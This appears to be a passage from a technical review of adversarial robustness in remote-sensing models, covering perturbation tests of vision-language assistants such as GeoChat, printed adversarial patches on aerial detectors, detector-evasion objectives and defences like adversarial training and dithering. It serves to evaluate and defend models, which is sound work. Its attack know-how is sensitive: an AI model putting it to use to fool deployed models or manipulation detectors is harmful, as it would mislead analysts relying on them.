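Each training example has four versions: clean, altered image, altered question, and both altered. The starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers each version several times. A scoring rule compares all the answers with the correct one and picks the best and the worst of the whole pool. Direct preference optimisation then makes the best answer more likely relative to the worst, for the clean version and the version with both changes. The aim is for the model to give the same good answer whichever version it receives.

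The table gives accuracy before and after both changes.

| Task | Qwen3-VL-8B | RemoteShield | GeoChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 68.23 → 63.33 | 75.13 → 70.73 | 65.43 → 39.28 |
| Question answering | 71.38 → 58.34 | 89.47 → 86.65 | 80.98 → 48.97 |
| Locating objects | 53.95 → 49.35 | 68.50 → 64.40 | 25.15 → 7.35 |

GeoChat lost 26 points in classification in Min and colleagues' test, six times its loss in *REOBench* on images from the same dataset. Cloud and haze each lowered its score by only about a point in *REOBench*, so the reworded questions probably caused much of the 26-point loss, perhaps together with the blur and reduced contrast that Min and colleagues add to their fog. A test that alters only the images can miss much of an assistant's fragility.

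RemoteShield is more accurate than its starting model on every task, but the training clearly reduced the drop in score on perturbed inputs only in question answering, from 13.0 points to 2.8. In the other two tasks, the drop shrank by half a point. When Min and colleagues raised the strength of the cloud and fog from 0.10 to 0.85 in the object-location task, the starting model lost 18.2 points and RemoteShield lost 18.3. RemoteShield kept a larger share of its score because it started much higher, but the training did little to reduce the number of points lost.

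Just adding altered examples to ordinary training lowered the model's accuracy at locating objects in altered inputs from 49.35 percent to 48.20 percent. Learning from the contrast between good and bad answers does seem to help. RemoteShield also coped with an alteration absent from its training, in which Cyrillic letters replaced identical-looking Latin ones. But all these alterations came from fixed recipes, and Min and colleagues did not compute any perturbation against the trained model, so RemoteShield's scores are also averages.

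### Attacks and unfamiliar places

Conversely, hardening a model against attack might also help it handle natural variation, such as the different roofs of another country. Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) of ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, tested this in *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*. They considered attacks no real threat to most remote-sensing work, such as land-cover mapping, but wanted to know whether the defences were worth having anyway.

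They trained three networks to outline buildings in AIRS, a set of aerial images, and tested them on AIRS and on images of Vaihingen in Germany. One network had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had ordinary training with two more datasets. The attack changed pixel values in a single step, by at most 2 levels out of 255. It did more harm than blur or salt-and-pepper noise in all their experiments. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true buildings, in percent.

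| Training | AIRS, clean | AIRS, attacked | Vaihingen, clean | Vaihingen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74 | 63 | 58 | 44 |
| Adversarial | 72 | 68 | 62 | 54 |
| Ordinary, more data | 85 | 77 | 80 | 69 |

Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues conclude that robustness to attack and robustness to new geography seem uncorrelated. More data greatly improved the results in Vaihingen, but the network still lost 8 to 11 points under attack. Adversarial training cut the drop under attack to 4 points on AIRS and 8 in Vaihingen, but left the network far behind in the new place.

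The figures don't fit that conclusion neatly. Adversarial training raised the clean Vaihingen score by 4 points, and more data reduced the loss under attack by 3 points on both datasets. The network with more data also had the highest scores under attack, because its clean scores were so much higher. Three networks are too few to establish whether there is a correlation, but the table supports the view that neither remedy can replace the other.

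Their detection experiments separate the two properties more clearly, although they concern overfitting rather than geography. For one vehicle detector, more data raised the clean score from 53 to 62 but the score under attack only from 30 to 31. A defence that penalises sensitivity to small changes left the clean score at 53 and raised the score under attack to 36.

The specific numbers are weak evidence about today's models. The networks were small and convolutional, took only grey-scale input and were trained on a few labelled datasets, and the single-step attack was weak. A large encoder pretrained on images from around the world might need less help generalizing to new places, and adversarial training might affect it differently.

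Research on ordinary photographs has produced a similar result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that methods that help against synthetic perturbations bring little or no consistent benefit on real changes in the data. A buyer who needs a model to work in a new country, through haze and against an adversary would have to test it under all three conditions.

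## Attacks placed in the physical scene

Nearly all the attacks described so far edit the image file. An adversary who cannot access the file can change only the scene, for example by placing a printed pattern on the ground, and that change has to survive every step between the ground and the model's input. Haze, blur and a slanted view degrade the pattern, although they also lower the model's accuracy. The usual perturbation budget does not apply, so the pattern can turn the pixels it covers from black to white, but it leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

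### From the scene to the pixel

The pattern first loses colour in printing. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46 percent less vivid. Sunlight, shadow and glare then brighten or darken the pattern by an amount the attacker can't control. Haze reduces contrast by blocking some of the light from the ground and adding scattered light. If 70 percent of the light gets through, a difference of 100 levels between two parts of the pattern shrinks to 70.

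Viewing angle matters because a slanted view shortens a flat pattern in one direction. The pattern keeps 87 percent of its length at 30 degrees from vertical and half at 60 degrees.

The sensor then averages the light from the ground within each pixel, so any finer detail blends into one colour. Shrestha and colleagues express this as the number of printed dots per pixel in each direction:

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

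Here *R* is the number of dots across the pattern, *s* is the pattern's width in metres, and *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. If a pattern 2 metres wide has 256 dots across, each 5.6-centimetre pixel in a drone image spans about 7 dots in each direction, so it blends about 50 dots. With 0.3-metre pixels, each pixel spans about 38 dots in each direction, and the whole pattern is less than 7 pixels wide.

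Software changes the image again when data providers resample it to fit a map grid, when users resize it, and when compression discards fine detail. Even mild resizing can defeat an attack. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pasted an effective pattern into a satellite image, then shrank either the pattern or the image to 89.5 percent of its size. Either change removed the effect completely.

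### How many pixels an object covers

A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres. At a resolution of 0.3 metres, each pixel covers 0.09 square metres, so the car fills about 90 pixels. At 10 metres, each pixel covers 100 square metres, so the car covers about 8 percent of one. The table gives the same calculation for a printed sheet of one square metre, about the size that researchers have put on car roofs.

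| Resolution | Example | Pixels per car | Pixels per sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | COWC, a set of aerial photographs of cars | 360 | 44 |
| 0.3 m | xView, a set of satellite images | 90 | 11 |
| 10 m | Sentinel-2's sharpest bands | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 30 m | Prithvi-EO-2.0's training images | 0.009 | 0.001 |

At 10-metre resolution, a pattern on a car is too small to resolve and can only shift the colour of a pixel or two. Even repainting the car from perfect black to perfect white would change one pixel by at most 8 percent of its range. A transformer's 16-by-16-pixel patch covers a square of ground 160 metres wide, of which the car occupies 0.03 percent. At 0.3-metre resolution, a patch is 4.8 metres wide and the car could fill about a third of it.

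The physical attacks that are plausible therefore depend on the sensor. A marking on a vehicle might affect a model that uses drone images or the sharpest satellite images, such as a car detector or GeoChat. TerraMind and Prithvi use Sentinel-2 or Landsat images, whose resolution is too coarse for most vehicle-sized attacks, so an attacker would probably have to alter the surface of whole fields or large sites.

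### Optimising for an unknown view

An attacker can prepare for some of these changes by simulating them. The standard method, expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern that works on average across many random versions of the scene:

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\big[s(T(x,P))\big]$$

Here *P* is the pattern, *x* is a training image, and *T* is a random combination of changes in properties such as size, rotation or brightness. The score *s* is the detector's highest confidence that the image contains a car. Researchers often add penalties for colours that printers reproduce badly and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

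A pattern that has to work in many views is less effective in any one of them. Shrestha and colleagues measured this in simulation on 24 views from directly above. A pattern computed for a single view fooled the model every time, while one that had to work for every vehicle and view in the training set succeeded 58 percent of the time, and 42 percent once it also had to be printable. An attacker couldn't use the single-view pattern in practice without knowing the exact image in advance, so the strongest results from edited image files are a poor guide to how well a printed pattern would work.

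### Printed patterns on full-size vehicles

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patterns placed on or around three cars. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They attacked YOLOv3, a convolutional detector they had fine-tuned on COWC. They had full access to the model and optimised the patterns on earlier images of the same two places.

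The table shows how much of the detector's confidence each pattern removed. The first two results columns give averages over edited test images, and the last gives the range across the filmed cars and conditions.

| Place and position | Random pattern, edited images | Optimised pattern, edited images | Optimised pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66 to 80% |
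| Side street, on the ground around the car | 22% | 81% | 25 to 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25 to 79% |

The printed patterns clearly lowered detection confidence, although the results table supports a range of about 25 to 80 percent, not the 25 to 85 percent given in the text. A car can also lose confidence and still be detected. If its score starts at 0.9, a 25 percent loss leaves it at 0.68, above the usual cut-off of 0.5, while an 80 percent loss leaves it at 0.18, too low to be detected.

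Some of the loss may not be due to optimisation. Random patterns reduced confidence by 22 to 51 percent in edited images, presumably because they covered part of the car or changed its surroundings. Du and colleagues did not print random patterns for comparison. The 25 percent loss for the white car in the car park is smaller than the average loss from a random pattern in edited images of the same place.

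On the side street, the ground patterns did better than the roof patterns in edited images but worse when printed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) suggests that a roof pattern stays aligned with the car, whereas small placement errors or a change of view disturb a ground pattern. This is plausible, but the result for the printed ground pattern is based on only two measurements, one for each of two cars.

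Woo and Lee report the same physical results as Du and colleagues in every condition, and credit them in the table. Their new experiments are digital, so the paper isn't independent evidence from a second physical trial. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless cite it as one of two independent studies with evidence of a gap between digital and physical results.

Whether simulating weather during optimisation helps an attacker seems to depend on the measure. Du and colleagues found that adding simulated rain, snow and fog made the patterns weaker, even on images with simulated weather. Woo and Lee reach the same conclusion from the loss of confidence. But in all six of their comparisons, patterns optimised with weather lowered average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy) by 0.7 to 5.3 points more than patterns optimised without it.

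#### The desert trial

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, got a very different result. They hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep in the Mojave Desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put printed patterns on the Jeep and beside its route and recorded 22 video sequences, but found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

The same patterns had worked well in edited images. On a detector trained on COWC, the larger pattern cut average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern of the same size cut it to 0.27. The patterns also worked when Hartnett and colleagues pasted them into the desert footage, so the unfamiliar scenery can't explain the failure. Printed copies produced false detections in close-up phone photographs, but not when they were on the Jeep.

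Scale is a likely cause. One pattern was 160 pixels wide in images with 0.3-metre pixels, or 48 metres on the ground. The largest printed sheets were 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide, about one-fortieth of that width. A satellite image at that resolution would show such a sheet as roughly 4 by 4 pixels.

The attack was also weaker than it could have been. Hartnett and colleagues simulated random changes for only one pattern, and they varied only its size, which brought no improvement. Du and colleagues simulated changes in size, rotation, brightness and contrast, filmed from a lower height, and designed their patterns for the exact places they would film. Any of these differences could explain why their patterns worked. The desert trial is good evidence that a pattern that works digitally may fail outdoors, but weaker evidence that a well-prepared pattern would fail.

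### Scale models and simulated scenes

In the largest comparison of physical attacks on overhead detectors, Mei and colleagues printed patterns and tested them on 18 miniature aircraft at a scale of 1:400, which makes a 40-metre aircraft 10 centimetres long. They trained 20 detectors and ran four attacks. One came from earlier work on hiding people from cameras. Two came from *AP-PA*, described in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), and place patterns either on the aircraft or beside it. The fourth, from *CBA* (2023), changes the background around the aircraft.

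The background attack was by far the most effective in the physical tests. When the attacker had full access, ten of the 20 detectors failed to recognise any of the aircraft, and the other ten recognised some, with an average confidence below 0.44. A background computed on the smallest version of YOLOv5 also hid every aircraft from seven other detectors, including Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet. In the printed tests, the other attacks only slightly reduced the detectors' confidence, even with full access.

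YOLOv5 was generally the most robust detector in the physical tests and the older YOLOv2 the least, although YOLOv2 partly resisted patterns placed beside the aircraft. In edited images, Mei and colleagues describe the Swin Transformer as the most resilient overall. But in their white-box rankings, a different detector comes first against each attack: Swin Transformer, Cascade R-CNN, Faster R-CNN and VFNet. Faster R-CNN, which they call relatively easy to compromise, ranks first against one attack and second against another, so robustness to one kind of pattern is a poor predictor of robustness to another.

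These tests provide better evidence about the effects of printing than about the effects of distance, because the camera was close to the scale models and the light did not pass through kilometres of air or reach a satellite's sensor. At full size, the background pattern would have to cover the ground around an aircraft tens of metres long. Three of the four attacks came from the same research group's earlier papers, so an outside replication would be valuable.

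#### The effect of height

Shrestha and colleagues' simulation shows how quickly an effect can fade. They rendered a city with exact camera positions and placed a 2-metre decal on three vehicles that they had not used to optimise it. The target was SegFormer-B0, a transformer that labels every pixel, and the attack succeeded when the model no longer found the vehicle. Viewed from almost directly above, the success rate fell with height:

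| Height of camera | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 3.6% |

Across all heights, the rate was 28.9 percent within 10 degrees of vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees. An ordinary decal of the same size almost never fooled this model, so the decline reflects the loss of the optimised pattern. Each height band has only 55 to 68 views of the three vehicles, but the drop is too large to be explained by chance results in a few images.

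The four detectors in the simulation were much harder to fool. They lost 3 to 7 percent of the vehicles with the optimised decals and 1 to 5 percent with an ordinary decal. Optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points. Du and colleagues' figures therefore warrant caution because they include no printed control, although their patterns could look like anything and had to work in only one place.

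Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, from distances equivalent to heights of 21 to 49 metres. The attack succeeded in none of the 21 usable pairs of photographs, each with one photograph taken with the decal and one without. They report an upper bound of 13.3 percent on the true success rate *p*, because at any higher rate the chance of no success in 21 independent trials, $(1-p)^{21}$, would be below 5 percent.

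The bound is looser than it looks, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the bound rises to about 35 percent. The test could also easily have missed a real effect, because it used the RetinaNet detector, which the decal had fooled only about 5 percent of the time in simulation. At that rate, 21 independent trials would produce no successes about a third of the time, even if the printed decal worked as well as the simulated one. The only success came from a closer shot, outside the simulated range of heights.

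### What nobody has tested from orbit

| Trial | Physical objects | Camera | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Prints with three full-size cars | Balcony at 40 m, drone at 60 m | YOLOv3 |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Prints with one full-size Jeep | Drone, mostly at 120 m | Four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Mei and colleagues | Prints with 18 aircraft at 1:400 scale | Close to the models | 20 detectors |
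| Shrestha and colleagues | Prints on two die-cast vehicles | Equivalent to 21 to 49 m | RetinaNet |

None of these trials attacked a geospatial foundation model, and none photographed a pattern from a satellite. A short search in December 2026 found no trial that did either, but it was too limited to rule one out and did not cover unpublished military tests. Du and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to networks that process satellite imagery, but their highest camera was 60 metres above the ground. Woo and Lee cite further work on printed patterns, including a 2025 paper on background patterns for aerial detectors.

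On this evidence, physical constraints may remove much of the threat. The desert trial failed completely, the simulated attack's effect had almost disappeared by 60 metres, and a car is smaller than a pixel in images from many of the satellites that supply data for foundation models. An attacker also has to commit to one pattern without knowing the date, light or angle of the next image, and usually can't check whether it worked.

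The opposing view is that there are too few realistic trials to tell whether physical attacks work. Only two trials used full-size vehicles, four vehicles in total, and their results conflict. The trial with the negative result used a weakly prepared attack, and tests on miniature aircraft show that a printed background can defeat many detectors at once. No one has tried a physical pattern optimised on a public encoder such as CLIP, which might allow a single object to affect several downstream models. Attacks made by editing images suggest this could work, but they don't show whether the effect would survive printing and distance.

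The pixel arithmetic is enough to show, without a trial, that the sceptical reading is almost certainly right for vehicle-sized patterns and sensors with pixels of 10 metres or more. For aircraft, ships and large roofs in images with 0.3-metre pixels, enough detail could reach the model for an attack to work, but there is too little evidence to say how often it would. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 12 percent success rate from zero would take about 100 usable pairs of images from a fixed viewpoint. A satellite would need a separate pass, or a separate object in the same scene, for each of those images.

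## How defences have fared and what a sound test requires

Most defences against adversarial perturbations either retrain the model on attacked images or clean each image before the model processes it. The evidence for both comes mainly from encoders for photographs and from small radar networks. The value of that evidence depends on whether the attacks were adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. A defence tested only against older attacks may have a new weak point that nobody has looked for.

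### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the model learns from the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximisation is an attack, usually a few steps of projected gradient descent, and the outer minimisation is a training step on the attacked image. Perturbations lose their effect as the weights change, so training computes new ones for every batch. RemoteShield's training does not include the inner maximisation.

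Each attack step in adversarial training needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so an update with ten attack steps takes about 11 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the usual extra compute at five to ten times the original. For the larger Prithvi-EO-2.0, which took about 58,000 GPU-hours to train, that would add roughly 290,000 to 580,000 GPU-hours.

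Hardened models also tend to be less accurate on clean images, probably in part because they stop using faint patterns that are informative but easy for an attacker to reverse. The developers of a foundation model could take on both drawbacks once by hardening the encoder for everyone. Otherwise each user has to harden a downstream model, with smaller drawbacks each time but repeated across many users.

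### Hardening the encoder once

The developer of a shared encoder doesn't know the users' tasks, so the loss can't depend on their labels. FARE, a method for hardening CLIP, compares embeddings instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Training pulls the hardened encoder $g_\theta$'s embedding of an attacked image towards the original encoder $g_0$'s embedding of the clean image, so existing heads should still work. An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked images with their class names, which requires labels. Both methods fine-tune CLIP briefly on ImageNet.

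Wang and colleagues hardened an encoder, ΔCLIP, from the start of pretraining. Training used about 5.8 billion samples from a web collection and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. To save compute, they began with images 112 pixels wide and two attack steps, and used 336 pixels and four steps only for the last 128 million samples.

The table gives each encoder's percentage accuracy in matching images to class names, with and without an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255.

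| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, not hardened | 76.6 | 0 | 61.4 | 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 22.5 | 6.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 37.8 | 5.0 |

On photographs, ΔCLIP kept most of its accuracy under attack and lost little on clean images. The protection did not carry over to EuroSAT's satellite scenes, where none of the hardened encoders under attack did clearly better than the score of about 10 percent expected from guessing among the ten classes. This fits Nern and colleagues' finding that a hardened encoder was much more sensitive on images unlike its training data.

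Wang and colleagues tested each encoder with two strong attacks from AutoAttack, computed on that encoder's own weights. This is a reasonable adaptive test because adversarial training has no separate cleaning step for an attacker to bypass. Their comparison of clean accuracy is harder to interpret because ΔCLIP is larger than the other encoders and was trained on different images. They also tested the encoders without trained heads. On EuroSAT, the original CLIP is far more accurate with a trained head than when it matches images to class names, so a trained head might also recover much of the clean accuracy lost in their test.

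The choice of tuning images may affect clean accuracy more than hardening does. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) hardened a smaller CLIP on everyday photographs with a budget of only 1 level. The hardened CLIP scored 25.8 percent on clean EuroSAT images, while the same CLIP tuned on clean versions of the everyday photographs scored 24.4 percent, so hardening caused no additional loss. Under a 100-step attack, the hardened CLIP scored 12.4 percent, which is close to chance.

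Their study also found that weak attacks during training limit what the model learns. The usual method computes perturbations against a single phrase, such as "a photo of a dog". In a test on six animal classes, these perturbations always lowered the image's similarity to that phrase, but only 65 percent of them lowered its similarity to fuller descriptions of the animal. Computing perturbations against five descriptions at once raised accuracy under attack from 31.5 to 35.4 percent, averaged over 15 datasets that the encoder had not trained on. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the hardened model's accuracy fell to 30.1 percent.

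An obvious next step is to make an encoder more robust by training it on adversarial overhead images. *AdvFLYP* (2026) adversarially fine-tunes CLIP on a million image-text pairs from the web, and the same procedure could use the roughly 5 million overhead pairs in RS5M. Searches in December 2026 found no adversarially fine-tuned version of RemoteCLIP, GeoRSCLIP or a masked-image encoder such as SatMAE or Prithvi, though they may have missed one. Researchers have applied adversarial pretraining to overhead images, but only for object detection.

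### Hardening each downstream model

Defence research in remote sensing has mostly hardened individual models. *REOBench* describes earlier robustness studies as limited to models for specific tasks, such as detectors and scene classifiers. Even a single model can be difficult to harden. A detector, for example, has to both locate and name objects. *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, by Ci, Liu and colleagues, aims to reduce conflicts between such objectives during adversarial training.

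When the encoder is frozen, a user can harden only the head. If the head is linear, this improves robustness only up to the limit that Nern and colleagues derived.

Adversarial training of an assistant can fail if its encoder is fragile. Wang and colleagues tried it on a version of LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP and got what they call a completely crashed model. The same kind of training worked with ΔCLIP as the encoder, raising accuracy on questions about photographs from 41.1 to 52.4 percent under an attack of up to 8 levels, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8 to 69.5 percent. This second stage of training took 32 GPUs about a day and a half. GeoChat and TEOChat both use an ordinary CLIP, so their developers might have to replace the encoder before hardening the rest.

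Hardening is much easier for small models with small datasets. *ARMOR* trained three convolutional networks on attacked radar images of vehicles (from the MSTAR dataset) and ships (from FUSAR-Ship). The attacks used 10 steps in training and 20 in testing, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | MSTAR, clean | MSTAR, attacked | FUSAR-Ship, clean | FUSAR-Ship, attacked |
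|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57 | 75.71 | 54.52 | 42.36 |
| AlexNet | 92.29 | 75.42 | 44.96 | 39.04 |
| Two-Stream | 94.76 | 83.79 | 52.05 | 41.81 |

The project mainly aimed to fit hardened networks onto small processors like those on satellites. It removed the channels that mattered least, rechecked accuracy under attack after each removal, and then stored most of the remaining weights as 8-bit numbers. AlexNet shrank to about an eighteenth of its size, while its accuracy under attack on MSTAR fell only from 75.42 to 73.11 percent.

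The attacker in these tests had full access to the hardened networks, so the results measure more than resistance to old perturbations. But projected gradient descent was the only attack, and a stronger set such as AutoAttack might lower the figures. *ARMOR* also reports no results for the same networks with ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much robustness they gained from hardening or how much clean accuracy they lost. The attacks altered finished images, and the changes did not have to resemble real radar echoes.

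### Changing 512 numbers in SAM

A cheaper approach leaves nearly all of a large model alone. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, hardened the Segment Anything Model by training 512 of its roughly 94 million parameters. They worked on the convolutional layers at the end of the encoder and split each weight matrix into three parts:

$$W=UPV^{T}$$

*U* and *V* contain the patterns that the layer responds to, and the diagonal matrix *P* contains the strength of each response. Training changes only the strengths, so it can strengthen or weaken the response to an existing pattern but can't create a new pattern. This limits the harm to normal performance and probably also the protection. The method ran about three and a half times as fast as tuning every parameter.

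SAM outlines an object after the user clicks on it or draws a box round it. Long and colleagues hardened it by training on attacked images from VOC. The table gives the percentage overlap between predicted and true outlines before and after hardening, under their own attack, which targets both kinds of prompt with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Test images | Clean, box | Clean, click | Attacked |
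|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 87.1 → 80.9 | 53.5 → 71.3 | 6.4 → 35.0 |
| COCO | 78.8 → 64.2 | 38.1 → 54.8 | 5.9 → 29.6 |
| SA-1B | 94.0 → 74.0 | 32.0 → 28.7 | 8.1 → 36.0 |

Across three attacks and four datasets, hardening raised the overlap under attack by 20 to 30 points. It also lowered the overlap on clean images with box prompts by 6 to 20 points, with the biggest loss on SA-1B, SAM's original training set. Two of the clean scores with click prompts rose, which suggests that the tuning also fitted SAM to the way objects are outlined in VOC and COCO. Some of the gain under attack may therefore come from better segmentation in general.

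Long and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attacks on the hardened model. If the perturbations came from the original SAM, the results apply to an attacker who has only the public weights. Such an attacker is realistic, but one with the hardened weights would probably do more damage. The tests also did not include models derived from SAM, such as the road-mapping model SAM-Road, so it is unknown whether hardening SAM would protect them too.

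### Dithering and other ways of cleaning an image

Users who can't retrain an encoder can process images before encoding them. *Dithering Defense* (May 2026) uses dithering, an old printing technique that represents many shades with a few. With three levels per colour, the values are 0, 127.5 and 255. A pixel value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the method subtracts the excess of 27.5 from neighbouring pixels it hasn't processed yet. This keeps the local average about the same but breaks up the fine structure of a perturbation. An optional blur then smooths the result.

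The main tests used the small DINOv2 model and a perturbation budget of 3/255. The table gives classification accuracy on photographs, in percent. The stronger attack averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so the perturbation survives processing. The adaptive version also simulates the reduction to a few levels.

| Defence | Clean | Projected gradient descent | Stronger attack | Adaptive version |
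|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89 | 0.00 | 0.39 | Not reported |
| Blur only | 90.83 | 88.60 | 69.72 | 67.37 |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.74 | 87.81 | 75.23 | 69.33 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.83 | 88.99 | 79.55 | 77.33 |
| Diffusion-based cleaning | 80.60 | 79.42 | 79.42 | 77.98 |

Diffusion-based cleaning, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it, gave similar protection but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 14 points.

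Blur alone provides most of the protection. Adding dithering raised accuracy under the stronger attack by about 10 points, but it barely improved PaliGemma's captions. Under that attack, the captions scored 16.53 on a standard metric with blur alone and 16.59 with both.

The adaptive attack was too weak to establish whether the defence is robust. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack computes the gradient as if rounding had not happened, a standard workaround. But the paper describes no attack that includes the blur, which is easy to differentiate exactly. One setting of the attack also left even the *undefended* model at 91.61 percent accuracy, so that setting was ineffective. The reported worst cases come from settings that did work, but the 77.33 percent should be treated as an upper estimate of accuracy against a well-informed attacker.

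A smooth perturbation would be a good candidate for an adaptive attack, because dithering preserves local averages and blur removes mainly fine detail. The optimised clouds that misled GeoRSCLIP were smooth and survived mild blur. The defence worked better for a larger DINOv2 model in image retrieval. Three-level dithering without blur kept the score at 88.85 under the stronger attack, compared with 88.91 for the undefended model on clean images. That test did not include an adaptive attack.

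Blurring and reducing the number of intensity levels may also damage overhead images more than photographs. The blur averages over blocks of 9 by 9 pixels. At 0.3 metres per pixel, each block is 2.7 metres across, which is wider than a car. Reducing each band to three levels would also destroy most of the detail in reflectance measurements. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* argues that methods that restore only the pixels can leave a small residue of the attack, which can grow as it passes through the network.

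### Detecting manipulated satellite images

Detectors are meant to identify altered images. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) of the Institute for Defense Analyses compared 20 detector architectures. Some had conventional pretraining, some were trained on Earth-observation data, and some were vision-language models. The study used equal numbers of images from each class and covered generated content, pixel-level perturbations and adversarial patches.

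The detectors usually recognised generated content and patches more easily when the test images resembled the training images. Their most common failure was confusing authentic images with subtly perturbed ones, the kind of attack that matters most for a shared encoder. They also performed worse on unseen variants of the manipulations and on images from outside sources. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that good benchmark scores do not ensure reliable screening in operation.

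Their abstract mentions no attack on the detectors themselves. Unseen variants are a harder test than familiar ones, but an adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that fools both the mapping model and the detector:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

*D* is the detector's manipulation score, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If the detector is built on a public encoder, the attacker already has much of what is required for this calculation.

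A robust encoder still finds the airfield in an attacked image, whereas even a perfect detector only warns that the image is suspect, and the user must then find another image or ask an analyst to look. Detectors of edited files may also miss a physical attack, because a photograph of a printed pattern on a roof is unedited.

False alarms are another difficulty, because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose 10 images in 100,000 are attacked, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Only nine of its about 1,009 alarms would be real. Small test sets can't rule out such a false-alarm rate. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype with 30 manipulated and 30 authentic images. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 30 authentic images could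 still have an underlying false-alarm rate of more than 9 percent.

### Requirements for a sound test

A sound test of a geospatial encoder would first separate the effect of shared weights from that of similar pretraining. That takes several surrogates for each victim, chosen so that neighbouring rows differ in as few respects as possible:

| Surrogate | What it shares with the victim's encoder | What the result measures |
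|---|---|---|
| The same public encoder | Weights before tuning | Exposure to a grey-box attacker |
| The same design retrained from a new random start | Design, images and objective | How much transfer survives without shared weights |
| The same design trained on photographs | Design and objective | The effect of the pretraining images |
| CLIP or DINOv2 | Little or nothing | Exposure to an attacker with no satellite model |

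Existing studies omit the retrained copy more often than any other comparison. Retraining a large encoder would be expensive, but a small version would be enough for this comparison.

The victim models should include each encoder both frozen and fully fine-tuned, preferably with LoRA as an intermediate case. The number of labels should also vary, because it may determine how much protection fine-tuning gives. The tasks should include at least one that depends on the whole image, such as scene classification or retrieval, and one that depends on position, such as segmentation or change detection. Attacks on general-purpose encoders affected these two kinds of task differently.

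Running the attack once on the visible bands and once on all bands, with a separate perturbation budget for each band, would show how much protection the non-visible bands give. Every comparison should include random noise of the same measured size.

Any test of a defence should recompute the attack on the complete defended system, including its cleaning steps. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker should average gradients over many random draws. Several simple checks can expose an attack that isn't working properly:

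- More steps or a larger budget should not make the attack less successful.
- A very large budget should bring accuracy close to zero.
- An attack with full access should do at least as well as one transferred from another model. The cloud attack on RemoteCLIP failed this check.

An image should count as robustly classified only if the model gets it right under every attack *a* in the set *A*:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{a})=y_i\big]$$

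The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *A* includes the clean image. Suppose a model labels 100 clean images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 30 of them, with 10 in common. Each attack alone leaves 70 percent accuracy, but the model labels only 50 images correctly under both, so its accuracy against an attacker who can try either is 50 percent.

A test must report clean accuracy alongside this number, both for the defended model and for the same model without the defence. Otherwise, a model that always outputs "forest" would look robust despite being useless, because attacks never change its output.

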